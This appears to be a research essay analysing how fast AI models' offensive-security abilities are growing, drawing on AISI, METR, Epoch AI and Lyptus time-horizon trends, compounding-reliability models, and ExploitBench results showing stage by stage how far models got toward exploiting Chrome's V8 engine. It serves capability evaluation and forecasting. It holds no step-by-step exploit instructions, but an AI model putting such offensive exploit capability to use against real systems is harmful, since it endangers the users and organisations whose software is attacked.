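Fithian (2026) questions the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon across that whole range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If security tasks follow the same pattern, which Fithian did not test, some of the fast growth in short security horizons during 2025 may have come from crossing this range.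 This pattern would not explain a sudden gain on tasks that take people a whole day.

### Security horizons before and after April 2026

AISI applied METR's method to its own self-contained security tasks, which include reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and attacks on websites. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the 50 per cent horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time was probably no longer than that.

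In February 2026 it made a new estimate of 4.7 months, this time for the 80 per cent horizon. The figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Dropping any one model from the data gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release was responsible for the faster pace.

AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would bring that to about 40 minutes by early April. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but 40 minutes is a reasonable estimate of what AISI could have expected from a typical leading model that spring. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take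 people eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

This is strong evidence that the models were above the trend, but weak evidence of how far above. Researchers need tasks long enough for a model to start failing before they can measure its 80 per cent horizon, and AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Beyond 12 hours, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. According to The Decoder, the resulting chart shows the two newest models rising sharply above both trend lines, with very wide uncertainty bands.

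The six longest tasks are also a small sample, and they may happen to be easier for an AI than their human times suggest. AISI has only a few human timings for them. Across the whole collection, it timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest.

AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold. This low cap understates what the models can do, especially recent ones. AISI kept it to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. Every model had the same cap, so longer runs don't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend in this result. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task on every attempt.

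Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately estimated the pre-April trend using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50 per cent horizon grew from 30 seconds with GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. Lyptus calculated that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024.

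Those horizons come from runs of up to two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend. The larger budget doesn't account for all of that gain because, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. An agent that succeeds some of the time would have solved a few of them on a second try with no extra tokens. Even so, comparing horizons from tests with different budgets can mislead, because the effect of the budget could easily be as large as the jump in question.

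The table compares the doubling times and adds the yearly growth that each one implies. None of the estimates includes Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

| Source of results | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 | 3.3 times |
| METR, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
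| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 50% | early 2023 to mid-2025 | about 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Security | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Security | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |

Growth is faster in the more recent period in all three series, so progress in both software and security had been speeding up for more than a year before Mythos Preview appeared. Measuring the spring models against a trend from 2019 counts some of that earlier acceleration as part of the jump. AISI's comparison with the 4.7-month trend avoids most of this problem, and the two models were still well above that trend.

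### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI studied the same question using benchmark scores rather than how long tasks take people. It combined results from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into a security version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index.

A plain average would not work. No model has taken every test, and a score of 50 per cent on a hard test means more than the same score on an easy one. An index of this kind instead gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and predicts the score as

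score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, but METR sets a task's difficulty in advance from how long it takes humans, while here the difficulty comes from how well the models do. Easy tests help distinguish between older models, which score zero on the hard ones. In NL2Bash, for example, a model only has to turn a plain English instruction into a command.

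The method requires an estimate of the highest score a perfect model could get. Epoch AI set this at 65 per cent for ExploitGym, because many of the flaws in it probably can't be exploited. Mythos Preview's 157 successes therefore count as about 27 per cent of what was possible, rather than 17. For CyberGym, Epoch AI set the maximum at 95 per cent, because about one description in twenty is too vague to identify the intended flaw.

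Since early 2025, the leading models' index scores have risen roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the old pace, developers would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The line includes models from several companies, so Anthropic's catching up with OpenAI doesn't count as progress for the whole field.

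Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development, although the two intervals overlap between three and five months. The models could differ despite the overlap because some of the uncertainty is probably about the trend line, and moving the line would change both estimates in the same direction.

Much of the seven-month lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's collection of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic said Mythos Preview exploited every contract it was tested on. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared only after the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, when most existing tests were already too easy.

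That timing creates a weakness in the index. The trend line is based mostly on older tests, while Mythos Preview's distance above it depends heavily on newer, harder ones. The two groups are connected only through models that took both kinds of test. If the new tests also reward a somewhat different skill, at which Mythos Preview is unusually strong, part of the seven-month lead comes from the change of tests. The number of attempts allowed also varies, from one on most benchmarks to eight on SCONE-Bench and 16 on OpenAI's ranges. These problems wouldn't eliminate the lead, but they make its size less certain than "about seven months" suggests.

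### Two versions of Mythos Preview

For several weeks, people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were sometimes talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given some testers an early checkpoint. The organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, received a stronger version on 7 April. Epoch AI scored the two versions separately and found the early one very close to GPT-5.5. Sceptics who saw little difference between the companies' models were therefore right about the early version. They were also relying on tests such as CyberGym, on which both models scored near the maximum.

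After testing one checkpoint, AISI received a newer one, which completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck with so few attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference, because every other model AISI had tried failed all ten times.

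AISI noted that a later version of the same model can bring a large gain in ability without a new release. If Epoch AI's scores are right, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was about as good at these tasks as GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead of trend, and the April version was better. Outsiders who saw only Opus 4.6 and the April version missed this intermediate stage. Anthropic has not said how much training separated the two versions of Mythos Preview, so the improvement may still have been quick.

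METR's published result is also labeled as coming from an early version of the model. That may be another reason its software trend changed so little when METR added the model.

### What came after

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, two months after Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Epoch AI, the new model is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview.

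CyScenarioBench gives an idea of what "modestly" means. Irregular built this benchmark to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack scenario. The score is the percentage of single attempts that finish the whole task. Mythos 5 scored 36.7 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 and Opus 4.8 16.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different companies are comparable. Even Mythos 5 fails most of the time, so the small difference between the two Mythos models is not due to both being near the maximum score.

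In July, AISI still ranked the April models' gains among the largest it had observed since it began testing. By then, the best security model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2, had about the same ability as Opus 4.6 on AISI's self-contained tasks and as Opus 4.5 on its ranges. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind by counting back to the release dates of those two models. This method gives the age of the matched models but doesn't measure the remaining difference in ability, which in this case included the entire April jump.

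The autumn models were stronger again. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy, and Mythos 5.1 came close to full marks on the Firefox test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index, which is not specific to security. These results are hard to add to the earlier trends because Zero Energy has no history of partial successes, the Firefox test has little room left for higher scores, and AISI's collection of short tasks was already too easy in April.

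### One break, a faster trend or noise

Chance is the weakest of the three explanations, because two models from different companies beat AISI's trend in the same month and both of Epoch AI's intervals lie entirely above zero. Still, analysts looked closely at Mythos Preview because it stood out, and luck usually explains part of the lead of whichever model stands out most from a large group. The two models also took many of the same tests, so any peculiarity of those tests would have helped both. The true lead is therefore probably somewhat smaller than seven months, but probably not zero.

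A single jump is harder to tell from a faster trend, but the two should look different in the months before April. If the pace of progress had doubled and stayed at the new rate, each month since would have added one month to the lead over the old trend, so a seven-month lead in early April would mean that the change began in early September 2025. Opus 4.5 would already have been more than two months ahead of the old trend when it came out in November, and Opus 4.6 would have been about five months ahead in February. Epoch AI instead describes Mythos Preview as well above a roughly straight line that runs from early 2025.

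A sharper acceleration is harder to rule out. If the pace had quadrupled, a seven-month lead would have taken a little over two months to build, and few leading models came out between early February and early April that could have shown the change. A three-month lead, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, would have taken even less time. In May, AISI wrote that the two models could be "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend.

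If Mythos Preview had been a freak result, the next models should have fallen back towards the old trend line and its record should have stood until about November, but Mythos 5 beat it in June. If the whole field had jumped once and then continued at its previous speed, Mythos 5 should have been better than Mythos Preview by about two months of ordinary progress, and "modestly above" fits that well. It also fits a moderately faster pace, because the difference over two months would be small.

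Evidence about the slope since then comes mainly from general tests. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had raised Anthropic's general index once without lastingly changing the slope. METR later published a chart of that index which includes some unreleased models, and dprkay (2026) redrew it with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos Preview fits the points quite well, but only if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times its earlier value. According to dprkay, METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change of slope. dprkay worked from the chart alone because METR had permission to share very little of the underlying data. At the steeper slope, each year would bring a little over seven extra months of progress at the old rate, about as much as Epoch AI found in the April jump in security.

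## How small gains in reliability become large gains on long tasks

Mythos Preview's lead of several months over the security trend was large, but it does not obviously explain a rise in the Firefox score from 0.8 to 72.4 per cent. Compounding could explain the rest. An exploit takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the attempt, so modest gains in reliability at each step multiply into a large gain in the overall success rate. Some compounding must have occurred, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much of the rise it can explain.

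### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing the whole task is then

*P* = *p*^*n*.

The table applies this to a task of 50 steps. The last two columns show how many steps in a row the same model could complete with a 50 or an 80 per cent chance of success.

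| Reliability of one step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps | 22 steps |

If reliability on each step rose from 90 to 99 per cent, a tester who measured single steps might call it steady progress, while one who checked only the finished task would see models go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

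The lengths come from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At a success rate *s*, the length is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is approximately −(1 − *p*), so the length is roughly inversely proportional to the mistake rate. Raising *p* from 98 to 99 per cent halves the mistake rate and doubles the length.

Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To double its 50 per cent horizon from 8 steps to 16, a model has to raise its step reliability by about four points, from 91.7 to 95.8 per cent. The next doubling takes about two points and the one after that about one, so scores on single steps flatten out even as the horizon keeps doubling.

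### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets round this by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive material. If *h* is the agent's half-life and *t* is the length of the task,

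*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. The half-life is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third as long, and the 99 per cent horizon about one-seventieth. Ord uses this half-life model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

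This curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two, but Ord judged that both curves fitted METR's data about equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, its 80 per cent horizon would be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tried the same idea on 50 puzzles from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by writing programs. They used the fastest human solutions to measure each puzzle's length, sorted the puzzles into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the results of each of 22 model set-ups. The median R² was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they point out that solving one of these puzzles usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which little work remains. An exponential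 curve can evidently fit tasks that aren't long chains of steps, so a good fit is weak evidence that such chains cause the decline.

Other results count against a constant rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, puts models' 80 per cent horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50 per cent horizons, not a third. Humans depart from the curve even more. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than a fifth of the time on tasks of 12 hours. At a constant rate, their success at 12 hours would be about 0.4 per cent. (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, not four.)

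In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible curve,

*P*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*),

where *λ* sets the scale. The failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is smaller and rises if *k* is larger. The best fit was a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

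That doesn't necessarily follow, because METR's data combine many tasks, and some are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 47 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall sharply after the first hour, even though it is constant within each task, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and mostly easy ones remain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a fitted *k* below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task. Ord had raised a similar possibility in a footnote to the first essay.

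*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay responding to Ord, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, rather than treating the task as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an AI model with horizon *h* has a chance of *h*/(*h* + *t*) of succeeding at a task of length *t*. According to the essay, this approach explains the data about as well as Ord's original model.

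### An experiment with running totals

Curves fitted to finished tasks can't show what happens from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues therefore built a task with very simple steps. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure is a mistake in carrying out the steps.

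The experiment covered seven open models with reasoning switched off. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, gave the correct total less than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that were equally good at the first step, so a one-step test would have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

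The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was correct, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Larger models were less affected by length but not by errors, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when their past answers contained mistakes.

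Reasoning before answering removed this effect. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained wrong answers or only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reasoning models are trained with rewards for completing tasks, which may make them less likely to continue patterns in the earlier text. Their earlier reasoning is also removed between turns, so they work through each turn from scratch.

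Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while the related reasoning model R1 managed over 100. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the simple formula holds, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940, which means they were 99.99 and 99.95 per cent reliable per step, a difference too small for most tests to detect.

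Keeping a running total is much simpler than writing an exploit, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Reliability also depends on the kind of step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a model could keep adding one to a written counter in conditions where it failed to keep a running total.

Models that reason can still do worse on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, chains of 24 simple calculations and longer chains that began with the same 24. The model got all of the first 24 right in 87 per cent of runs on the short chains and 72 per cent on the long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered the success rate on the first 48 by about 31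 percentage points.

### What the Firefox results imply

Nobody has to know how many steps a Firefox exploit takes in order to apply the formula. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview faced the same *n* steps, with reliabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and overall success rates *P*₁ and *P*₂, then *n* cancels out:

*H*₂/*H*₁ = ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₂ = ln *P*₁ / ln *P*₂ = ln 0.008 / ln 0.724 ≈ 15.

Mythos Preview would have to attempt a chain of steps about 15 times as long to fail as often as the older model. If an exploit takes 50 steps, reliability per step rose from 90.8 to 99.4 per cent. If it takes 200, reliability rose from 97.6 to 99.8 per cent. In both cases the newer model made mistakes less than a fourteenth as often, which is a substantial gain even when the rise in percentage points looks tiny.

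A fifteenfold increase is nearly four doublings, or about 18 months of progress at AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. According to *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Two months of progress at AISI's rate would have raised the Firefox score from 0.8 per cent to just under 3 per cent.

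Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, so its true success rate is uncertain, but this makes little difference on a logarithmic scale. Any rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent implies an 11- to 21-fold gain in horizon, or 16 to 21 months of progress. A faster trend would matter more. METR's central estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggested that horizons might be doubling every two months. At that speed the same gain would take about eight months, which is still four times the actual gap.

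If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line of Epoch AI's index and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that line, nine months of progress separated them. For that gap, the formula gives a Firefox score of about 28 per cent. Opus 4.6 may well have been below the line, since it trailed GPT-5.4 badly on ExploitGym, so some of the remaining difference could be Anthropic catching up.

Under this model, the jump is equally sudden for short and long chains, because each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate with its square root. Starting from 0.8 per cent, successive doublings give about 9, 30, 55 and 74 per cent, whether the exploit takes ten steps or a thousand. One doubling earlier, the rate would have been 0.006 per cent, and 250 attempts would almost certainly have produced no successes. Compounding therefore makes early progress hard to see, but the rise still takes several doublings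 once successes appear.

The later Opus models fit this picture better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 probably scored around 16 per cent, and Opus 5 scored 52.4 per cent. The second increase is more than twice the first in percentage points, but both are a little under threefold when the scores are converted into horizons.

### Errors and recovery

Neither assumption behind the formula holds for real agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the software runs, agents got 3.0 per cent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 per cent wrong after an incorrect one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

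This clustering makes a flawless run more likely than you would expect from the average error rate. At the software rates, about 4.8 per cent of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, an agent would have a 25 per cent chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of a software run, without a mistake. Because errors cluster, the chance is 43 per cent. Preventing a first mistake also helps more than the formula predicts, because it prevents the mistakes that tend to follow.

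Recovery can change the result even more. Suppose a model repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do lasting harm. Its chance of completing the task becomes

*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^*n*.

On the 50-step task, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right succeeds about 8 per cent of the time if it repairs none of its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, it succeeds 28 per cent of the time, and if it repairs four-fifths, about 60 per cent. The last result is the same as for a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs none of its mistakes.

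Gains in accuracy and recovery also multiply each other. A hypothetical model that errs on 10 per cent of steps and repairs a tenth of its errors completes a 50-step task about 0.9 per cent of the time. A second that errs on 3 per cent of steps and repairs four-fifths of its errors succeeds 74 per cent of the time. The difference is like the jump on Firefox, though neither ability improved fifteenfold.

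How often agents recover from mistakes depends a good deal on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task after a first mistake in 30.5 per cent of runs overall, with rates of 72 per cent in software engineering and 19 per cent in computer use. Software agents often overlooked their errors until a failing test or error message exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but lacked the feedback to fix it.

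Exploit development is closer to software engineering in this respect, because an agent can run its exploit and see whether it worked. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents a "task verifier", a trusted tool that checks whether their output achieves its goal. The agent can then keep trying until it succeeds. They found such tools useful for discovering and fixing vulnerabilities.

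A better model won't necessarily be better at recovering from errors without such help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7 per cent. One proposed reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to find. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7 per cent of its wrong steps in two tests of tool use. But the revised METR paper compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

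The published Firefox scores don't separate accuracy from recovery, so better recovery may have played a large part in the jump. But AISI measured its horizons with agents that could already notice and repair mistakes, so its 4.7-month estimate includes any progress in recovery up to February 2026. To explain the timing of the jump, recovery would have had to improve much faster that spring than before.

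### One task, repeated 250 times

Different tests of the same two models imply widely different increases in horizon. If the simple formula were correct, every test would imply the same increase, because the number of steps cancels out.

| Test and measure of success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Implied horizon gain | Months at AISI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% | 15 times | 18 |
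| Firefox, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84% | 11 times | 16 |
| ExploitGym, exploit | 1.7% | 17.5% | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CyberGym, crash | 67% | 83% | 2.1 times | 5 |

The design of the tests probably explains much of the difference between their results, though Mythos Preview may also have improved more at some skills than at others. ExploitGym covers hundreds of flaws, some fairly easy and others impossible, and a better model gains only on those in between. In the Firefox test, almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws, so the test is close to a single task repeated 250 times. If a new model is just good enough to do a task that the previous model narrowly failed, the result changes on nearly every run.

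Anthropic also ran the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. That four-to-one ratio is much smaller than ninety to one.

Sonnet 4.6 oddly did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised them as promising but couldn't turn them into usable primitives. With the flaws gone, it explored the other crashes more thoroughly. An early choice about where to spend effort could affect everything that follows, so the steps in a long task may not be equal and independent.

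Zhao compared repeated runs in METR's data to estimate how success changes on a single task. If an agent had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at every task of a given length, two runs on the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeded at half the tasks and always failed the rest, both runs would succeed half the time. The data show strong agreement between runs. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected from independent runs.

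This much agreement suggests that success on any one task falls steeply near the limit of an agent's ability, more steeply than the average over many tasks does. Zhao's median estimate of *k* for leading models is about 1.9 in one release of METR's data and 2.6 in another. With a curve of that shape, to explain the Firefox scores the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 15^(1/*k*), which depends heavily on *k*.

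| Curve | Implied horizon gain | Months at AISI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single task, *k* of 1.9 to 2.6 (Zhao) | 3 to 4 times | 7 to 9 |
| Constant failure rate, *k* of 1 (Ord, 2025) | 15 times | 18 |
| Average over tasks, *k* of 0.6 (Ord, 2026) | about 90 times | 31 |
| Difficulty rating, *h*/(*h* + *t*) | about 325 times | 39 |

The two largest gains come from curves that describe a mixture of tasks, so they don't suit a test that is nearly one task repeated. Zhao's single-task estimates are a better match in principle, and they roughly agree with the nine months suggested by Epoch AI's index. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion roughly estimated from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, that the 50 per cent horizon rose from 6 hours to 34. The contributor warned that these horizons could be far off because nobody knows the highest achievable score on that test.

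Zhao's estimates are uncertain too. They come from general software tasks, not exploits, and *k* can be treated as the change in risk during a task only if the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. In Zhao's experiment with chains of calculations, they were harder. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, the newer METR data no longer showed a *k* reliably above 1 for any of the ten leading models.

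Even the lowest estimate in the table, about seven months of progress, is more than three times as long as the time between the two releases. Compounding made the jump look steeper, but at the previous pace of improvement it explains only part of the jump.

The formula's remaining weakness is that it treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time at each of 49 steps but only 1 per cent of the time at the fiftieth. It completes the task in 0.8 per cent of attempts. If its success rate at the hard step rises to 93 per cent and nothing else changes, it completes the task in 73 per cent. These rates almost exactly match the Firefox scores, even though the model improved at only one step. Only results for the separate stages of an exploit could show whether the actual improvement was general or limited to a few hard steps.

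## Which stage of the work earlier models could not pass

Earlier models may have already learned most of what an exploit requires but always failed at the same hard stage. Once a model could pass that stage, its success rate would have jumped from almost zero to the rate at which it could complete the remaining stages.

Tests that grade partial progress can distinguish this account from a general rise in reliability. If a single stage blocked the older models, they should have done about as well as Mythos Preview up to that stage and then stopped. If reliability rose generally, Mythos Preview should have been ahead at every stage.

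### How ExploitBench grades an unfinished exploit

ExploitBench, the test by Lee and Brumley on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, gives the most detailed record of partial progress. The flaws are hard enough that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each one. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities and group these into five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

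- **Reaching the flawed code.** The agent's input makes V8 run the lines that the patch changed. The agent has the patch, so this is mostly a reading exercise.
- **Triggering the flaw.** The input makes the vulnerable version misbehave in a way that the fixed version does not.
- **Control inside the sandbox.** The agent turns the fault into dependable power over the memory that V8's sandbox encloses.
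- **Access outside the sandbox.** The agent can locate, read or change memory in the rest of the program.
- **Takeover.** The agent redirects the program and then runs code of its own.

The grading program checks all of this itself instead of relying on the agent's claims. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, it hides a random value and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the check three times with memory arranged differently, and the exploit must pass every time. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it.

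A primitive that works in 60 per cent of memory layouts passes all three checks only 22 per cent of the time, so partly reliable primitives tend to score nothing. Unlimited submissions reduce this effect, because agents keep any credit they earn.

Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave Lee and Brumley the results and transcripts to verify.

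### Where each model stopped

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of its three runs.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
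| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail test would have scored these models 18, 0, 0 and 0. The last three models still made a good deal of progress, since each gained partial control through at least a dozen flaws.

Dividing each count by the one above it gives the chance that a model which has reached one stage also reaches the next.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
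|---|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the flaw | 90% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| From triggering to control inside the sandbox | 95% | 48% | 50% | 70% |
| From inside the sandbox to outside | 60% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| From outside to running its own code | 86% | 0 of 2 | none got this far | none got this far |

These percentages are approximate because a model can sometimes skip a stage. For instance, flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript seldom cause a crash, so a model might control one without first getting credit for triggering it.

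Lee and Brumley sort the nine models they tested into three groups. Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 could trigger some flaws but rarely or never gained control of anything. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox but did not get out of it. Mythos Preview did not stop at either stage. Cheng and colleagues call the sandbox "the next capability cliff", which implies an earlier one, and report that only models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress inside the sandbox.

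The earlier jump looks more gradual across all nine models. The numbers of flaws they used to gain control inside the sandbox are 0, 0, 0, 3, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 35. For access outside it, the counts are seven zeros, then 2 and 21. This step may really be more abrupt, or too few of the nine models may have been good enough to show the values in between.

By Lee and Brumley's counts, Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 21 of 35 flaws, so it could now pass this step, but it was still the model's weakest. They write that its chance of getting out was "essentially 1", but that figure covers only the 21 flaws on which it did get out, so it is true by definition.

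The contrast between models is clearer in individual runs. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox in 41 of the 99 runs in which it had gained control inside it. GPT-5.5 escaped in 2 of 31 such runs, Opus 4.7 in none of 24, Sonnet 4.6 in none of 21 and GLM 5.1 in none of 4. Together, the older models escaped in 2 of 80 runs, far too few for bad luck to explain the difference.

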